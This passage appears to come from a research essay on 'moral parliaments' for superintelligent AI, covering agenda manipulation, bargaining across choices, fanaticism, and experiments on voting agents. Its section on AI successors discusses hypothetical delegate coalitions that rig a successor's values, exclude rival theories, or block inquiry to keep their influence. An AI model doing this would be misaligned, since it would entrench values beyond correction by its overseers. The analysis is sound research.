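These limits would protect a human legislature better than a superintelligence's parliament. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small when there are many voters, but 100 delegates who represent three theories have only three sets of preferences. Unless one theory has a majority, they vote like a committee of three, and the yolk is large. The program that runs the parliament would also have access to each theory's recommendations, and could hold a million votes in the time a legislature needs for one. A limit on how far each proposal may depart from the current plan would help. In one of Feld and colleagues' examples, the limit is six times the yolk's radius. When the current plan is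 ten radii from the centre, this limit cuts the furthest possible outward move by more than two thirds, and at thirty radii it cuts it by nine tenths.

The remaining assumption is that voters don't look ahead. Voters who do look ahead can limit what the agenda setter achieves if she has to announce the whole agenda in advance. But *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that this protection can disappear when she chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote.

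The cycle of three plans illustrates their argument. Suppose the setter likes A best and C least, the current plan is C, and she may make two proposals. She first proposes B. If B passes, she will propose A, which beats B. If B fails, she will propose it again, and it will beat C. The delegates foresee this, so they treat the first vote as a choice between ending with A and ending with B. The utilitarians and virtue ethicists prefer A, so they vote for B, even though the virtue ethicists like B least of the three plans. The AI ends up with A, although two thirds of the delegates would rather have kept C.

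This works whenever every option other than the setter's favourite has an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, proves that if this condition holds for a finite list of n options, and nobody is indifferent between any two of them, she needs at most n − 1 rounds. The condition is easy to meet. Adding side payments to any decision is enough, unless the voting rule gives someone a veto, so a currency for buying votes would give the setter more power. Combining issues can also be enough, because in the standard model decisions with three or more dimensions almost always meet the condition. The setter also needs a final round. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work in which her power shrinks sharply if voters can reconsider forever.

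Under proportional chances voting, the setter can get her favourite option even without a cycle if she can keep calling fresh votes until it wins. If one delegate in 100 votes for it each time, it has a 95% chance of winning within 300 votes.

In a superintelligence, the agenda setter would be whatever part of the system writes the proposals, and it could influence decisions through the order of votes without controlling any delegates. The designer could remove the effect of order by having the delegates rank or score a complete list of options at once, with no repeat votes, but someone or something would still have to write the list.

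### Jenny's two choices

Even an honest agenda setter has to decide which questions the delegates settle together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show why this matters with the example of Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Her credence is split equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Each cell of the table lists the utilitarian score first.

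| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

The utilitarian delegates rate killing only 1 point above letting two people die, but they rate reducing extinction risk 19 points above helping homeless people. The common-sense delegates rate letting two people die 19 points above killing, and helping homeless people 1 point above reducing extinction risk.

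Suppose Jenny uses the Nash bargaining solution, with each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point. If she treats the choices separately, each has only two options, so each bargain is a fair coin toss. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the average score is 0 for both theories. She has a one-in-four chance of killing someone and giving the money to homeless people, which scores −9 on both.

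If Jenny treats the two choices as one decision with four options, the delegates can make a deal in which the utilitarians give way on the killing and the common-sense delegates give way on the money. She then lets two die, funds work on extinction risk, and is certain to score 9 on both theories.

Decision theorists call treating the choices separately a small-world framing and treating them together a grand-world framing. The weighted sum gives the same result under either framing, because the 19 points outweigh the 1 point in each choice. This holds as long as the theories agree that the two issues are independent and the theories' scores stay on a fixed scale. If Jenny applied variance normalisation to each choice separately, both choices would be ties, and she would be no better off than with the coins.

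Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the largest possible frame is the fundamental one, but nobody can use it in practice, and there is no special reason to treat any particular smaller frame as the correct one. A usable theory should therefore give roughly the same answers in most small frames as in the largest one, but the Nash bargaining solution does not.

Michael Plant, a philosopher who co-wrote the marketplace model of bargaining, is less worried. In *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), he imagines a student with 40% credence that reducing existential risk is the priority and 60% that reducing poverty is. She must choose a career and decide where to donate. If she treats the questions separately, she splits both her money and her working life, and probably achieves little for either cause. If her internal representatives settle both questions together, they might agree on a career in one cause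 and give most of her donations to the other. Plant accepts that such planning is hard, but replies that planning a life is already hard for someone with no moral doubts. When critics say that nobody can calculate the welfare each act will produce, utilitarians similarly reply that this makes utilitarianism difficult to apply but doesn't make it false.

The reply answers the charge that bargaining is wrong in principle, but it understates the practical problem. A utilitarian who miscalculates lacks time or information and can expect to do better with more of either. Jenny already knows every number in her table, yet she can work out each bargain perfectly on its own and still average 0 when she could have had 9. To do better she has to combine the choices, and she can't tell from either one alone that she should.

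### One decision for everything

Newberry and Ord point out that if a moral parliament settles narrow questions one at a time, its decisions can add up to a sequence that every theory ranks below some other sequence the person could have followed. The problem shrinks as each decision covers more choices, and it disappears if the parliament meets once to settle every choice the person will ever face. But that decision would be so complex that it would give the person little or no practical guidance. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense and convening the parliament for well-defined decisions with serious moral stakes.

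Unlike a person, a superintelligence with enough computing power might be able to settle all its choices in advance. Its delegates could negotiate a single policy at the start, specifying what to do in every situation that might arise. No trading partner could then lead it through a cycle of trades, because the delegates would never vote again. The delegates might still have circular preferences among whole policies. The AI would therefore have to compare all the policies at once, because if the delegates voted on them in pairs, the order of the votes could again decide the result.

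The AI would give up a good deal for this consistency. After a single Nash bargain, it would act as if it were following a weighted sum, with the intertheoretic comparison set by that bargain, and the parliament would have no further role.

The policy would also depend on what the AI believed on that day. Suppose Jenny's delegates make their deal before they know which choices will arise, and the question about money never comes up. The utilitarians have then conceded on the killing and received nothing in return. They might accept this as bad luck if the original probabilities were sensible, but if the AI had greatly overestimated the chance of the second question, the deal was unfair from the start. The bet on the size of the universe, which left a theory with no votes even though it had half the credence, is an extreme example. Delegates who settled everything in advance would make every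 such bet they could find.

Moral theories that nobody had formulated by the first day would have no delegates in the negotiation. The policy could include instructions for responding to new moral arguments, but the original delegates would have to agree on those instructions, and some would expect to be worse off under them. If the designers later found that they had misdescribed a theory, they could correct the mistake only by reopening the bargain. If the AI reopened it often, it would lose the consistency that settling everything at once was meant to provide.

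A compromise would be to hold one session for each large group of related decisions and record what each theory's delegates conceded, for delegates to consider in the next session. This would capture most of the gains in a case like Jenny's if the AI put both choices in the same group. Some inconsistency between sessions would remain, and whoever defined the groups would gain some of an agenda setter's power.

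### The price of avoiding fanaticism

Newberry and Ord argue that avoiding fanaticism almost inevitably requires some inconsistency. They rely on a result from Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) explains the result with a story. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only a tenth of a percent. But after 50,000 swaps, your ticket for 10^50,000 years has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

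Any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three features:

- **Recklessness:** it recommends giving up any sure good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough prize.
- **Timidity:** it sometimes allows one to refuse a slightly smaller chance of a prize, however much bigger the prize becomes.
- **Non-transitivity:** it ranks one gamble above a second and the second above a third, but not the first above the third.

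The proof follows the story. If a ranking isn't timid, there is always a bigger prize that makes up for a slight drop in probability. Enough slight drops lead from certainty to any probability above zero. If the ranking is also transitive, it must place the last gamble above the sure thing, so it is reckless.

An example with moral theories shows how different rules lead to each of these features. Suppose a superintelligence can create seven kinds of digital mind, from the most complex to the simplest. With the same resources, it can make ten times as many minds at each step down in complexity, and their lives are equally good if they count morally. All 100 delegates think the most complex kind counts. Ten fewer think so at each step down, which leaves 40 for the simplest kind. Any delegate who thinks one kind counts also thinks all the more complex kinds do.

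An AI using the weighted sum would give everything to the simplest minds, because a 40% chance that a million of them count outweighs one complex mind that certainly does. This rule is reckless, because if the list went on, with the credence falling by a tenth at each step, the AI would keep moving down it to minds that almost certainly don't matter.

If the delegates vote between neighbouring kinds, the simpler kind wins every time. The first vote is 90 to 10, and the last is 40 to 10 with 50 delegates indifferent. But the most complex kind beats the simplest 60 to 40. The parliament has avoided the extreme option, but its choices now form a cycle, as Newberry and Ord would expect.

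If failing to agree means creating no minds at all, the Nash bargaining solution gives about 11% of the resources to the most complex kind of mind, 10% to each of the next five and 39% to the simplest. If each step multiplied the number of minds by a trillion instead of ten, the simplest kind's share would rise only to 40%. This is a form of timidity, because even a vast increase in what may be at stake hardly affects the decision.

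The example requires the delegates to share a scale of value, which they do because they disagree only about which minds count. The devil can't begin the series of deals with a Kantian and a utilitarian if nobody can say that one theory's prize is ten times as large as the other's. So the result is most serious for a parliament whose theories are variants of one another.

Both ways of avoiding cycles have odd consequences. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that an infinitely good outcome is impossible. If they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything searching for one when they could have built a utopia. Timid agents may have to let events in remote parts of the universe, which they cannot affect, determine what they should do. For example, if value has an upper limit, creating another happy world adds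 less when there are already many happy worlds elsewhere.

Beckstead and Thomas also show that one reckless theory can make the whole agent reckless. Suppose an agent meets the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem, and also prefers one gamble to another whenever some theory ranks the first higher and none ranks it lower. The weighted sum it maximises must then give every theory a positive weight. If even one theory puts no limit on the value of a prize, the sum has no limit either, so the agent is reckless. A superintelligence that negotiated its weights on the first day and then applied them to situations the policy hadn't covered would have this problem.

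Philosophers disagree about whether recklessness is a mistake. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that the intuitions against it can't be defended in every case. Recklessness and timidity are faults only from some points of view. In the example of the digital minds, no other use of the resources would please every delegate more than the one chosen by the bargain or the weighted sum. By contrast, an AI that gives up resources to go through a cycle of choices and end up where it started is worse off by the standards of every theory in its parliament. This is a strong reason not to let the delegates settle its choices by separate votes on pairs of options.

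## Would the parliament preserve itself as the AI changes?

Some votes change the parliament itself. An AI that can rewrite its own code or train a replacement has to decide which values the new system will have, and few decisions will matter more to the parliament's delegates.

Participants in two MIRIx workshops in Boston, supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran into this problem and described it in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, where they called it ensemble stability. Suppose an AI that combines several value systems by something like voting is building a more powerful successor, and a proposal would give the successor only some of those value systems. Delegates of the value systems it includes will vote for the proposal, and the rest will vote against it. The participants looked for a voting system that reliably prevents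 this, but nothing they tried worked.

### Who would exclude whom?

Suppose the utilitarians have 40 seats, the Kantians 35 and the virtue ethicists 25. The utilitarians and Kantians could vote by 75 to 25 for a successor without virtue ethics. If they kept their seats in the same ratio, their shares would rise to 53% and 47%. But any two of the three parties have a majority, so other deals are possible.

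| Parties that join | Their shares in the successor | Party left out |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarians and Kantians | 53%, 47% | virtue ethicists |
| Utilitarians and virtue ethicists | 62%, 38% | Kantians |
| Kantians and virtue ethicists | 58%, 42% | utilitarians |

The Kantians and the virtue ethicists each do best by joining the other. If delegates only want the largest share, these two groups will leave out the utilitarians, whose theory is the most probable of the three.

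Delegates who look further ahead would hesitate to build a two-party successor. In a parliament with only the virtue ethicists, the Kantians would hold 58% of the seats and could build another successor without them. In each of the other pairs, the larger party could do the same to the smaller. The virtue ethicists would therefore refuse to join either party, and the Kantians would refuse to join the utilitarians. The full parliament survives because every two-party parliament would collapse. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) reaches the same conclusion in a general model of groups whose decisions affect who holds power later. In that model, an arrangement is stable when the alternatives that powerful groups would prefer are themselves unstable.

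This protection depends on the exact number of seats each theory holds. If four theories have 40, 24, 21 and 15 seats, the three smaller parties can exclude the largest by 60 votes to 40. Their new shares are 40%, 35% and 25%, as in the parliament just described, where no two parties would dare to exclude the third. The first exclusion is therefore safe for all three. The protection also disappears if delegates can write a permanent guarantee of each other's seats into the successor's code. The Kantians and virtue ethicists could then exclude the utilitarians without either fearing later exclusion, and a superintelligence would probably be good at writing such guarantees.

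### Striking first

If the delegates believe that a lottery weighted by votes decides the outcome, no party needs a majority. Even the virtue ethicists could vote for a successor of their own and expect a 25% chance of getting it. If every party did this, each would have a chance of complete control equal to its present share of the seats. A contributor to the *Polymath-style attack* discussion noted that such a successor would make every later decision depend on a single draw. A party might win the same number of decisions on average, but it would lose the chance to trade.

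Suppose complete control is worth 100 to each party, exclusion is worth 0, and the full parliament is worth 60 because of the deals it allows. The table shows what the virtue ethicists expect.

| | Both other parties vote to keep the parliament | Each of the other parties votes for its own successor |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethicists vote to keep the parliament | 60 | 15 |
| Virtue ethicists vote for their own successor | 70 | 25 |

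Each of the three parties does better by trying to take over, whatever the others do. If all three try, they expect 40, 35 and 25, although each could have had 60. Under the hidden plurality count, two of them do even worse, because the utilitarians win outright with 40 votes while everyone believes the outcome is open.

The delegates could avoid this by agreeing in advance never to vote for such a successor. The contributor thought this would be in each delegate's interest before anyone knew which proposals would come up and in what order. But some might refuse to sign if they expected a chance to lock their opponents out first. On the numbers above, the virtue ethicists expect 70 if only they make an attempt and 36 if only the utilitarians do, so they would refuse if they were more than about 71% sure they would move first. The delegates therefore have to agree early, and the program has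 to enforce the agreement, because every party will later be tempted to break it.

### Rules for changing the rules

The workshop participants saw a special rule for building successors as the one alternative to a better voting system, but they thought it would be hard to define "successor" without loopholes. If the rule covered only AIs more powerful than the current one, a majority could build an equally powerful AI and give it a permanent assignment, or divide the work among a thousand narrow systems. Covering every program that acts for the AI would require a moral parliament even in simple programs, such as a thermostat's. A majority could also keep all the delegates but give some of them too little computing power to bargain well.

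A designer could instead judge changes by their effects and forbid anything that reduces a theory's influence unless credence in that theory has fallen. But ordinary decisions also reduce a theory's influence. For example, once the parliament has used a galaxy for one project, the delegates who wanted it for another have less to bargain over.

Requiring unanimity for any change to the parliament would stop open exclusion, as long as changing the unanimity rule also required unanimity. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) gives an example of a voting rule without this protection. School bond measures in California needed two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that threshold. In 2000 a proposition to lower it to 55% passed with 53.4%.

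Barbera and Jackson describe a constitution by two numbers, the votes needed for ordinary business and the votes needed to change the ordinary rule. They call it self-stable if no other ordinary rule has enough supporters to replace the existing one. They prove that self-stable constitutions always exist, but they call it "dangerously simplistic" to use one rule for both purposes, because in many societies no such rule is self-stable. Their proofs don't cover exclusion, since their voters never lose the right to vote. Still, a parliament could have the same weakness as California. If a majority could repeal the unanimity rule, it could then exclude a theory by a second majority vote.

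Requiring unanimity would let a theory with a single seat block a repair to the system, or demand concessions for allowing it. Delegates might also block changes that would help them. Acemoglu and colleagues find that groups may resist efficient reforms because of the further changes these would lead to. For example, the virtue ethicists might want a faster successor but vote against it because a faster system would make it easier to exclude them later.

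### Would every theory want to stay?

Guarantees would matter less if every theory gained from belonging to the parliament. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when all the parts of a composite agent benefit from belonging to it. They represent an agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, higher for outcomes it favours. To form the composite, they raise each member's probability for an outcome to the power of that member's weight, multiply the results across members, and rescale the products to add up to 1 over all outcomes. An outcome's value to a member is the logarithm of the member's probability for it. A member benefits if this value is higher on average under the composite's probabilities than under its own.

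Suppose two members with equal weights both give 70% to a compromise. One gives 29.9% to outcome A and 0.1% to outcome B, and the other does the reverse. The composite gives the compromise about 95%, and each member's average value rises from −0.62 alone to −0.53 under the composite. But if each member gives the compromise only 60% and raises its 29.9% to 39.9%, its average value falls from −0.68 to −0.72, so both would do better alone.

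Lee and colleagues prove that two members with different probabilities can't both benefit when there are only two possible outcomes. If the composite agent averages its members' probabilities, a rule they compare to a random dictator, no member can gain unless another loses. If it instead multiplies them and there are three or more outcomes, everyone can gain, but for some groups of agents no choice of weights achieves this. In a parliament of such a group, no division of seats would give every theory a reason to stay. An agent can also benefit as a whole while one of its parts loses, much as utilitarianism might gain from the parliament while one of its variants did not.

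One of their results is more encouraging for an AI that changes by small steps. If a composite can be formed from members who all strictly benefit, so can any composite close enough to it, although the members may have to change slightly. But a much more powerful successor would be a large step. Members in this model can gain because the composite is more decisive than they are alone, so a delegate who is certain what she wants has almost nothing to gain in that way. Lee and colleagues also do not model votes to expel members.

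### Who would vote to learn more?

Fixing seats permanently would prevent exclusion, but it would also keep the AI from acting on what it learned. If good new arguments lowered its credence in virtue ethics from 25% to 10%, the virtue ethicists ought to have 10% of the seats. The prospect of losing seats would give them a reason to stop the AI from hearing those arguments.

Plant raises this objection against his own bargaining approach. A philanthropist has 60% credence that poverty is the priority and 40% that AI safety is, and she suspects that studying moral philosophy would move her to 50% for each. The poverty delegate opposes the study because it would lose influence, and the AI safety delegate supports it. Plant is unsure whether the poverty delegate would forbid the study or whether the AI safety delegate would use its own share of the time for it.

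The case is slightly odd, because a consistent reasoner's credence in a theory already equals the average of the credences she might have after study, so she can't expect study to raise it. But the problem remains without that expectation. Suppose two theories have 50% credence each, and each assigns 1 to spending a budget on its own priority and 0 to spending it on the other's. For a fee, an oracle will reveal which theory is true. If we take these scores at face value, their weighted sum is 0.5 without the oracle and 1 with it, so the oracle is worth up to half of what is at stake. Bargaining delegates who divide the budget get 0.5 each. With the oracle, each has an even chance of controlling the whole budget, which is also worth 0.5, so neither would pay anything.

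Plant suggests adding undecided delegates, who would value information because it would help them form a view. But until they formed one, they would have little basis for deciding how much of anything else to give up for information.

Another reply is that each delegate is certain of her theory, so she should expect the oracle to endorse it rather than see the answer as a coin toss. She would therefore give up as much as 0.5 to consult the oracle. No delegate has to change her mind when the oracle answers, because it is the decision-maker's credences that change, and the seats are reallocated to match them.

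This works for an oracle but less well for ordinary research. Suppose a study has a 60% chance of pointing to the true theory, and its result would move the credences to 60% for the theory it points to and 40% for the other. The weighted sum rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so the study is worth 0.1. A delegate who is certain of her theory expects her share to rise from 0.5 to (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.52, so the study is worth only 0.02 to her. The parliament would still undervalue uncertain inquiry, which makes up most of moral philosophy.

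Delegates would also try to steer research. If the AI could predict that a line of argument would count against Kantianism, the Kantians would regard that argument as misleading and vote to study something else. Plant credits Patrick Kaczmarek with the related suggestion that delegates would look for non-moral facts that might persuade others to share their existing preferences. The obvious precaution is to give inquiry a fixed budget and have the credences set by a separate part of the system that the delegates can't interfere with.

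The delegates could agree among themselves to cancel the effects of the AI's learning. A participant in the 2014 discussion mentioned that delegates might share the risk of losing influence when the AI revised its credences, but set the idea aside as a complication. For example, two parties with 50 seats each could promise to keep equal power permanently. The AI might later become 90% confident in one party's theory and still act as though the odds were even.

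A reply to Wei Dai, whose puzzle about the size of the universe showed how an early bet can leave a theory with no votes, offers a possible remedy. The decision-maker should honour the deals the delegates would have made earlier if they had had today's evidence, not the deals they actually made. If this rule also covered credences, it would cancel the promise of equal power, because a party with 90% of the seats would not have agreed to it. But it would also cancel useful deals, such as an agreement that each theory will get its way in whichever case matters more to it, which depends on the delegates not knowing which case will arise. The promise not to exclude anyone would be cancelled too, because a party that now knows it can exclude the others first would not have agreed to it. A designer who adopted the remedy would have to exempt that promise.

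### Fixed seats or changing values

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues against entrenching today's moral views in any form. Matthew Adelstein wrote it under that pseudonym while a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. He argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs, but only to AIs that change their values in response to good arguments. Like Bostrom, he worries about locking in present moral errors, which he compares to the ancient Egyptians imposing their values on every later society.

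Under the essay's proposal, the AIs should find and follow moral truths if there are any. If there are none, they should decide as a parliament of the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. In Adelstein's example, 50% of the members care about total welfare. Another 30% hold a person-affecting view, on which morality is about making people happy rather than creating more happy people. The remaining 20% think that adding a life is good only if its welfare is above a certain level. These shares are set after reflection has ended, so the members don't have to vote on whether to reflect.

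A superintelligence would need to act long before that process was over. Adelstein's argument is convincing against a parliament whose seats stay fixed at 40, 35 and 25, but a designer could entrench the method for revising the seats and let the numbers change. However, a majority could then exclude a minority and pass it off as learning. For example, the utilitarians and Kantians could design a successor that gave virtue ethics 1% credence and claim that the arguments had led it there.

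One test would be to show the present AI the same arguments and see whether its credences shift by about as much. If they don't, the majority may have rigged the successor's design, or the successor might be intelligent enough to understand something that the present AI can't. Comparing several successors would help to distinguish these explanations. Forethought's summary of an interview with Adelstein mentions training AIs with different approaches to evidence and checking whether they converge. If successors that the majority had not designed also gave virtue ethics 1%, there would be much less reason to suspect rigging.

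Convergence could still be a shared mistake, so a theory that loses its seats needs a way to regain them. For an early handoff, Adelstein recommends a legal process, similar to a constitutional convention, through which humans could take back control. Within a parliament, the part of the system that sets the credences could keep assessing theories that no longer have delegates. It would have to do this without waiting for a vote, since the remaining delegates would have a strong incentive not to call one.

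## What have the systems built so far shown?

No parliament that researchers have built could redesign itself or train a successor. Most are small: two neural networks steering a figure around a grid, a web tool for dividing a charity budget, or a few language models discussing a dilemma. But writing the rules as a program reveals several of the problems described so far, and some new ones.

### Trolleys on a grid

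Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman published the first working implementation in 2021, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. They trained agents by trial and error on small grids based on the trolley problem. A trolley moves one square per step towards a variable number of people. The agent can walk to a switch that diverts it onto a side track where someone else is standing. In some versions the agent can also push a large man into the trolley's path, or set off a "doomsday" that harms a great many people. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only the harm the agent causes.

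| Version | Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | do nothing | −X | 0 |
| | switch | −1 | −1 |
| Double | do nothing | −X | 0 |
| | switch | −2 | −1 |
| | push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Doomsday | do nothing | −X | 0 |
| | switch | −1 | −1 |
| | doomsday | −300 | −10 |

The weighted sum is easy to program, but its result depends on the units in which each theory's values are written. In the classic trolley problem with ten people on the track, it selects switching once utilitarianism has more than 10% credence. If the designer writes deontology's −1 as −10, which expresses the same preferences, the threshold rises to 53%. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore looked for methods in which a theory's influence depends on its credence, not its units.

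The designers decided against using lotteries to choose between moral theories. Their agent acts on a grid at every step, so with repeated draws it would almost certainly press a doomsday button eventually, even if the only theory in favor of pressing it had 0.1% credence.

### Voting on a budget

Their first method is Nash voting. Each theory has its own neural network, and every network gets the same voting budget for the whole episode. At each step, the networks cast votes for or against each available action. The program multiplies each network's votes by the credence in its theory, takes the action with the highest total, and deducts the size of each network's votes from its budget. Each network learns to cast the votes that earn the most choiceworthiness for its own theory.

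Credence multiplies the votes rather than the budgets because multiplying the budgets can make the result depend on how theories are counted. Suppose a vote uses up its square from a theory's budget, and utilitarianism has a budget of 0.6 and deontology 0.4. Utilitarianism can then cast a vote of 0.77 and deontology one of 0.63. If the designer splits deontology into two variants with 0.2 each, the variants can together cast 0.89 and outvote utilitarianism.

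In the classic trolley problem, the stakes had no effect on the outcome of Nash voting. The theory with more credence determined the result whether there were two people on the track or ten. With only one decision to make, a network gains nothing by saving any of its budget, so it spends everything on the option it prefers, however slight the preference.

Ecoffet and Lehman then gave the agent two trolley problems in a row, drawing a new number of people for the second but not refilling the voting budgets. The networks now saved votes when the first problem was minor, and the first decision became partly sensitive to the stakes. Storable votes are meant to work this way.

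In the double problem, Nash voting never chose switching, apart from minor artefacts, even though switching looks like a natural compromise. Switching harms two people, which is far better than ten on the utilitarian view, and it avoids the push that deontology scores at −4. Instead, the option favoured by the theory with slightly more credence won, as the choice of a party with a bare majority would in an open plurality vote.

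The compromise did appear occasionally when the networks trained without knowing their opponent. In each training episode, each network represented utilitarianism, deontology or an invented theory that scored switching −4 and pushing −1, so neither network could tailor its votes to one known opponent. In the test, utilitarianism always faced deontology, but the networks still voted as they had learned to in training. Like Bostrom and Ord's hidden plurality count, this method produces compromises by keeping delegates ignorant, and a capable delegate might work out who its opponent is.

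Ecoffet and Lehman also worried that a network might learn to create high-stakes situations for its opponents to make them use up their budgets, but they did not test this. It would be a form of extortion without threats, and banning blackmail between delegates would not stop it.

### Variance voting

Their second method, variance voting, takes tactics away from the theories. A program calculates how much each theory prefers each action, rescales the preferences by variance normalisation, and chooses the action *a* with the highest score:

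score(*a*) = sum over theories of *C* × (*Q*(*a*) − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + *ε*)

Here *C* is the credence assigned to the theory, and *Q*(*a*) is the total expected choiceworthiness, under that theory, of taking action *a* now and following the parliament's decisions afterwards. *μ* is the average of *Q* over the available actions, and *σ*² is the variance of *Q* across those actions, averaged over the situations the agent meets. *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero when, in each situation, all available actions have the same *Q*.

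Ecoffet and Lehman showed that this follows from Nash voting if a theory's votes must reflect its actual preferences, each vote uses up the square of its size from the theory's budget, and the sequence of situations is fixed. Using the budget as effectively as possible then produces these scores.

Variance voting took account of the stakes even in a single trolley problem because *σ*² is an average over many episodes, in which X ranged from 1 to 10. An episode with ten people therefore counts for more than an episode with two. Normalising each two-option choice separately would have made the gap between the options equal for every theory. If we treat the classic problem as a single choice, an agent with even credences should switch when X is above about 6. Had the training episodes ranged from 1 to 100 people, the same agent would switch only above about 58, and so would let ten people die.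 The agent judges whether stakes are high by comparing them with the cases its designers chose, which would be a serious concern for a superintelligence whose decisions were unlike anything in its training.

The method also found the compromise in the double problem. When the problem is treated as a single choice with ten people on the track, switching wins for any credence in utilitarianism between about 14% and 80%. With three people, it wins only between 57% and 80%. Ecoffet and Lehman saw the same pattern in their agent, which compromised when the credences were fairly close, and more readily as the stakes rose.

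The agent never chose doomsday, which is the worst option on both theories, but making it available changed many of the agent's decisions from switching to doing nothing. The rat experiments changed Abdullah's decision about grants in the same way. The −300 stretches the range of utilitarian scores so much that, after rescaling, the difference between one victim and ten hardly counts. In the single-choice version with ten people, the credence in utilitarianism needed for switching rises from 37% to 78%. Arrow's theorem implies that any method which respects unanimous preferences is open to some failure of this kind, but this one is especially awkward for a superintelligence, which would nearly always have some catastrophic action available.

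Deleting doomsday from the list would fix this example but not the general problem, because even a slightly credible third theory that favoured doomsday would put it back. Nash voting was not affected, because its networks did not need to use votes against an option that no theory supported.

### Delegates who expect to win later

Philosophers usually discuss one choice at a time, but an agent on a grid has to take several steps to do anything. In another version of the problem, a guard protects the large man, and the agent must lie to the guard before it can push the man. The lie itself doesn't matter under utilitarianism and is mildly wrong under deontology, so neither theory gives the agent a reason to lie and then not push.

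With a standard learning method, the agent often did that. The method scored each action for utilitarianism as though utilitarianism would also control the next step. Utilitarianism's vote for lying was therefore too strong, and deontology outvoted it at the next step. Ecoffet and Lehman corrected this by scoring each action according to what the whole parliament would do next. Delegates in a larger parliament would also need to account for votes they are going to lose, or they would keep starting plans they could not finish.

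Training with Nash voting was often unstable. When the agent faced two double trolley problems in a row, its behaviour kept changing until training ended, and it is unclear whether a stable result exists in that case. A cost that rose with the square of the vote, which economists usually prefer, made the instability worse. Where results kept shifting, Ecoffet and Lehman published the snapshot they judged most representative of the stable point. They trained each variant only once, so the experiments are better evidence for the general patterns than for exact boundaries.

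Variance voting was unstable in only one experiment, but there is a constructed case in which it can never settle. Two theories have equal credence, and the agent's first action determines which later choice it faces. If the first action favours one theory, the later choice raises that theory's variance, so its rescaled votes shrink and it loses the first decision. The same then happens to the other theory. Only an agent that randomised equally between the two actions would be stable. A parliament that recalculated its scales from its own recent experience could likewise keep reversing a policy without learning anything new about ethics.

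The networks were trained on a wide range of credences, so a designer could change the credences afterwards without retraining the agent.

### A parliament of language models

In 2023 Jonathan Ouwerx, Thomas Forster and Shak Ragoler proposed replacing the networks with language models that produce written arguments. *Automated Parliaments* gives each delegate three models. A generator writes an answer that fits the delegate's theory, a modifier edits the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores answers from 0 to 1 for how well they fit the theory.

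When there are three delegates, representing deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, each first answers the question. The answers then pass around the circle until each delegate has edited the other two delegates' answers. Finally, the evaluators score the three edited answers, and the one with the highest credence-weighted total wins. In an invented example about sharing food on a desert island, the deontologist first proposes equal shares for everyone. By the end of the round, the other delegates have changed this to shares in proportion to the calories people say they need, with a reminder not to lie about their needs.

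The modifiers would learn by reinforcement. A modifier earns rewards when its edited answer scores well with its own evaluator and with all the evaluators together. It also earns a bonus when the answer wins, but only if its own evaluator's score is above a threshold. This condition is meant to discourage delegates from abandoning their theories to please the others.

The delegates are supposed to believe that proportional chances voting decides the result, but the specified procedure is a weighted sum of scores between 0 and 1. It doesn't allow trading across issues, so the delegate of a theory with little weight cannot concede issues that matter little to it in return for influence on those that matter more. An editor could also cheat, and Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler mention edits that quote the previous answer only to call it immoral and replace it.

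The tests covered only the evaluators. Three chatbots, Claude, Bard and ChatGPT, received 40 answers to moral questions with scores that people had chosen for each theory, and then scored 20 more. The total squared errors were 2.98 for Claude, 3.39 for Bard and 3.78 for ChatGPT, compared with 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6 when the chatbots gave one score for all three theories. On average, the parliament's evaluators reduced the error by 57%.

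This is weak evidence for a parliament. A single score cannot match three different targets, and the chatbots in the comparison had not seen the 40 examples. The evaluators' typical error was still between 0.22 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The human scores were not very consistent either. The examples include two almost identical questions about breaking a promise, and the same answer gets 0.8 for virtue ethics on one and 0.6 on the other. Nobody in this study ran the debate, the editing or the training of the delegates.

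### Eight rules for one budget

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* works without debate. It represents each worldview as a list of weights from 0 to 1 for things such as animals, future people, justice and the avoidance of risk. The Kantian worldview, for example, gives humans full weight and animals none. The original tool has 19 hypothetical projects, each with estimates of how much good it would do if all its effects were fully valued and of how those effects divide among the things on the worldviews' lists. The tool combines these estimates with the weights to score each project on each worldview, and an allocation rule turns the scores into a budget.

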